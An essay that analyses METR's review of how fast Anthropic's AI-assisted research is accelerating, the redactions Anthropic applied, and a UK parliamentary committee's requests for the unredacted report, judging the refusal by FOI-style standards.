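A small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, was at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews with employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's results. METR called this access "unprecedented". It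 did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR published its report on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

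The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR's estimates from it vary a good deal with the method:

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
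| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A figure of 1.1 would mean that little had changed. METR settled on roughly two partly because of evidence it could not show readers. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR told readers that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" had been removed.

In its report, METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (the gains from better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who did not work on the report or see the unredacted version, adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are missing too.

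### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had already addressed the question in its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version and compared the two in a companion review.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two.

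The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But it left out how close the estimate was to two, the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, and how unsure the company was. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to ask for more information.

In the companion review, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison between the two versions, but let METR publish it.

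### The letters

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already invited Anthropic and three other developers to an October hearing on AI security. On November 27 its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, asking for the complete METR report and the basis for the redactions. The deadline was December 4, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

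White (2026) refused the same day, saying that the redactions removed confidential information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and "could accelerate other AI developers". White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) wrote back within hours. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, and asked for a copy of the unredacted report "on a confidential basis" by December 11. White's refusal came before this request, so it does not show that Anthropic would refuse to let MPs read the evidence in confidence. As of December 5, no answer appeared to be public.

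### Judging the refusal

Judged by the steps that an FOI reviewer would follow, the refusal fully meets only the first:

| Step | What Anthropic provided | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the ground | Commercial sensitivity | Yes |
| Specify the harm | Other developers could go faster | Partly |
| Show how disclosure would cause it | No explanation in the letter | No |
| Give a reason for each item | One reason for everything | No |
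| Release the harmless parts | METR's conclusions, the benchmark analysis and some of the supporting evidence | Partly |
| Weigh the public interest | An admission that secrecy makes checking harder | Partly |
| Let a reviewer decide | METR read the evidence but could not order its release | No |

Saying that disclosure "could" cause harm is too weak. The D.C. Circuit rejected that standard in the case over the draft report the FBI withheld, and a British authority must show that harm is at least likely. White also does not say in the letter what other developers would do with the information or how much time they would save.

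Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, came closer to describing a causal link. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible for the estimates of algorithmic progress, because a rival could skip months of failed experiments if the estimates show which methods worked. It is less obvious how a rival would use METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, unless those reasons also describe Anthropic's methods.

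METR's table of missing evidence is roughly half of an index of withheld items. METR says the table and its notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, which is more than most readers of a system card get. A full index would also give the reason for withholding each item, which only Anthropic can supply. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing sensitive information, but a developer could explain those privately to a reviewer.

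Anthropic did release a good deal of information. According to Mowshowitz, it allowed METR to use the scores of unreleased models, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also doesn't redact everything it can. Jurkovic and colleagues reported no redactions to their October review of another section of the August report, although that review drew on much less private information.

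Still, readers did not always get the best evidence. METR could report informal Slack polls in which employees estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR considered the polls very loose evidence. But it could not report the measures it found more informative, even in general terms that might have been harmless. Anthropic might have let METR say, for instance, how many of the withheld measures pointed to a more than twofold acceleration.

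METR was not a reviewer in the FOI sense. It recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. An order to release withheld evidence would not fill this gap, because METR never reached a conclusion. A regulator would have to commission the check.

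### Weighing the public interest

White's letter identifies a cost of secrecy but does not explain why the reasons for secrecy outweigh it. There are strong arguments on the other side.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) already cite METR's estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, as a reason for sharply shortening their forecasts. Even the most bullish had previously given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. All now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They calculate that AI by itself is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The reasons for the 80% figure used in that calculation are among the redactions.

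Whether Anthropic has met its own policy threshold also depends on the missing evidence. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's report, she thinks it already has. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether she is right. The threshold's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR's comparison period may have included an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

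METR's earlier work shows why somebody should be able to check its judgment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its February models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic's report presented. METR could find that weakness because it saw the argument and the evidence together. Readers of the November report cannot examine METR's judgment in the same way.

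The letter leaves out a good argument in Anthropic's favor. The company gave METR access voluntarily. If everything METR saw could later become public, Anthropic might refuse the next request and other developers might never agree to one. The D.C. Circuit used similar reasoning when it protected the nuclear industry's safety reports from disclosure. A law that gave officials a right to the evidence would weaken this argument, but until one exists, the public depends on companies' willingness to cooperate.

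A reviewer also has to consider how much more the public would learn from the redacted material. METR cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. Publishing all of it would let other researchers argue about the right figure, but would not produce an agreed one. The benefit is real but smaller than some demands for the full report suggest.

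### Speeding up rivals

The reason given, that disclosure "could accelerate other AI developers", contains a commercial claim and a safety claim. The commercial claim is that rivals would use Anthropic's results to catch up with it. The safety claim is that faster rivals would leave everyone less time to make powerful AI safe. In the letter, White calls the information commercially sensitive and does not expressly give safety as a reason. But White then mentions that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to "pace the frontier" and proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.

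The commercial claim is easier to judge. A rival that used the withheld evidence would gain a competitive advantage, and a commercial exemption should cover that kind of harm. Anthropic would have to prove the harm for each withheld item.

The safety claim deserves serious consideration because, if it is dangerous for AI to accelerate AI research, publishing a guide to doing it could be dangerous too, and could not be undone. But a developer could say the same about nearly any technical advance, and the argument always serves its financial interests. By withholding the information, Anthropic would keep its lead while continuing to accelerate its own research. Byrne concluded that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

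A reviewer could separate a real safety claim from a commercial one by asking whether disclosure would significantly speed up the whole field. Showing several developers how to automate their research might well endanger other people, whereas losing a customer to a competitor harms only the developer that loses the customer. The reviewer should also consider that disclosing good evidence of rapid acceleration might persuade governments to slow all developers down.

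Anthropic has already let METR publish that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is the fact most likely to spur on its rivals. A safety claim for withholding the rest of the evidence must therefore depend on what it reveals about how Anthropic sped up. That could justify withholding a breakdown of successful methods, but it is a weak reason to withhold a general account of why METR credits AI. Both claims depend on the harm from rivals going faster, so a reviewer who adds them together should count that harm only once.

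### An adequate notice

Only Anthropic and METR know exactly what the redacted passages contain, so the reasons below are invented. They show the level of detail that an adequate notice would have needed:

| Withheld evidence | How a rival could use it | What Anthropic could still release | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate measures | To see which stage of training is improving fastest and move staff there | How many measures point to an acceleration above two | After six months |
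| Estimates of algorithmic progress | To learn which methods are worth copying | A range for the total, without a breakdown by method | After six months |
| Details of bottlenecks | To avoid problems that cost Anthropic months | The types of bottleneck that METR considered, and whether any seemed likely to slow progress | After six months |
| Forecasts for a future model | To time a competing release | How accurate Anthropic's earlier forecasts were | When the model is released |
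| Reasons for crediting AI | To copy the way Anthropic uses its models in research | The argument in outline, without internal figures | After three months |

The notice should also have stated whether each harm was more likely than not, cited the evidence for that, and explained why the public interest favoured secrecy. One entry might read: "These estimates rank eleven training methods by the improvement each produced. Four are unknown outside the company. Two senior researchers estimate that a competitor with this ranking would save three to five months." An expert reviewer could check every sentence by reading the estimates and questioning the two researchers. The published entry would not name the methods.

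The review dates are set close together because technical secrets become outdated quickly, and more quickly if METR is right that progress is speeding up. At twice the old rate, a developer makes what used to be a year's progress in six months.

If Anthropic supported reasons like these with evidence, a reviewer would probably let it withhold the ranking of methods and the details of bottlenecks for now, but order it to release an outline of the reasons for crediting AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic should release at least a summary of the grounds for such an alarming conclusion.

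### A confidential copy for Parliament

The reasons White gave are much weaker grounds for refusing Byrne's second request. The evidence can speed up other developers only if they see it, and they would not see a confidential copy unless somebody leaked or published it. Anthropic would need a new reason to refuse, such as doubts about whether the committee could keep the evidence secret.

Those doubts would have some basis, because a Commons committee decides for itself whether to publish the evidence it receives, and parliamentary privilege protects it from being sued if it does. In 2018 a committee investigating Facebook learned that Ted Kramer, an American software developer who was suing the company, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents. The committee ordered him to hand them over and sent a Commons official to his hotel. A California court had sealed the documents, but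 Kramer complied, and the committee published many of them less than two weeks later.

The committee in that case used its power under the standing orders of the House of Commons to "send for persons, papers and records". Byrne's letters are requests, but his committee has the same power and could follow them with a formal order. Ignoring such an order can be a contempt of the House, but in practice the House has little means of punishing anyone. It last fined somebody in 1666 and last imprisoned somebody in 1880. In April 2019 it admonished the political strategist Dominic Cummings for refusing to give evidence to the Facebook inquiry, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser that July. In 2021 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to disobey a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse, but Parliament did not enact the proposal at the time.

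A committee can order people in Britain to produce documents, but it also cannot enforce an order in the United States, where Anthropic has its headquarters and presumably keeps the evidence. White could truthfully reply that the London office does not have it. The US Congress is in a stronger position, because Anthropic is under its jurisdiction and defying a congressional subpoena can be a crime. Mowshowitz, who wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in order to get the report, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

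Anthropic and the committee could still agree on safeguards. A few MPs and a specialist adviser, whom Commons committees can appoint, could read the evidence at Anthropic's London office without taking a copy. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could help them interpret it.

FOI law would add little risk. The UK Act covers the House of Commons, but section 34 exempts information whose release would infringe parliamentary privilege. If the institute kept its own copy, only the ordinary exemptions, such as those for confidential and commercial information, would protect it.
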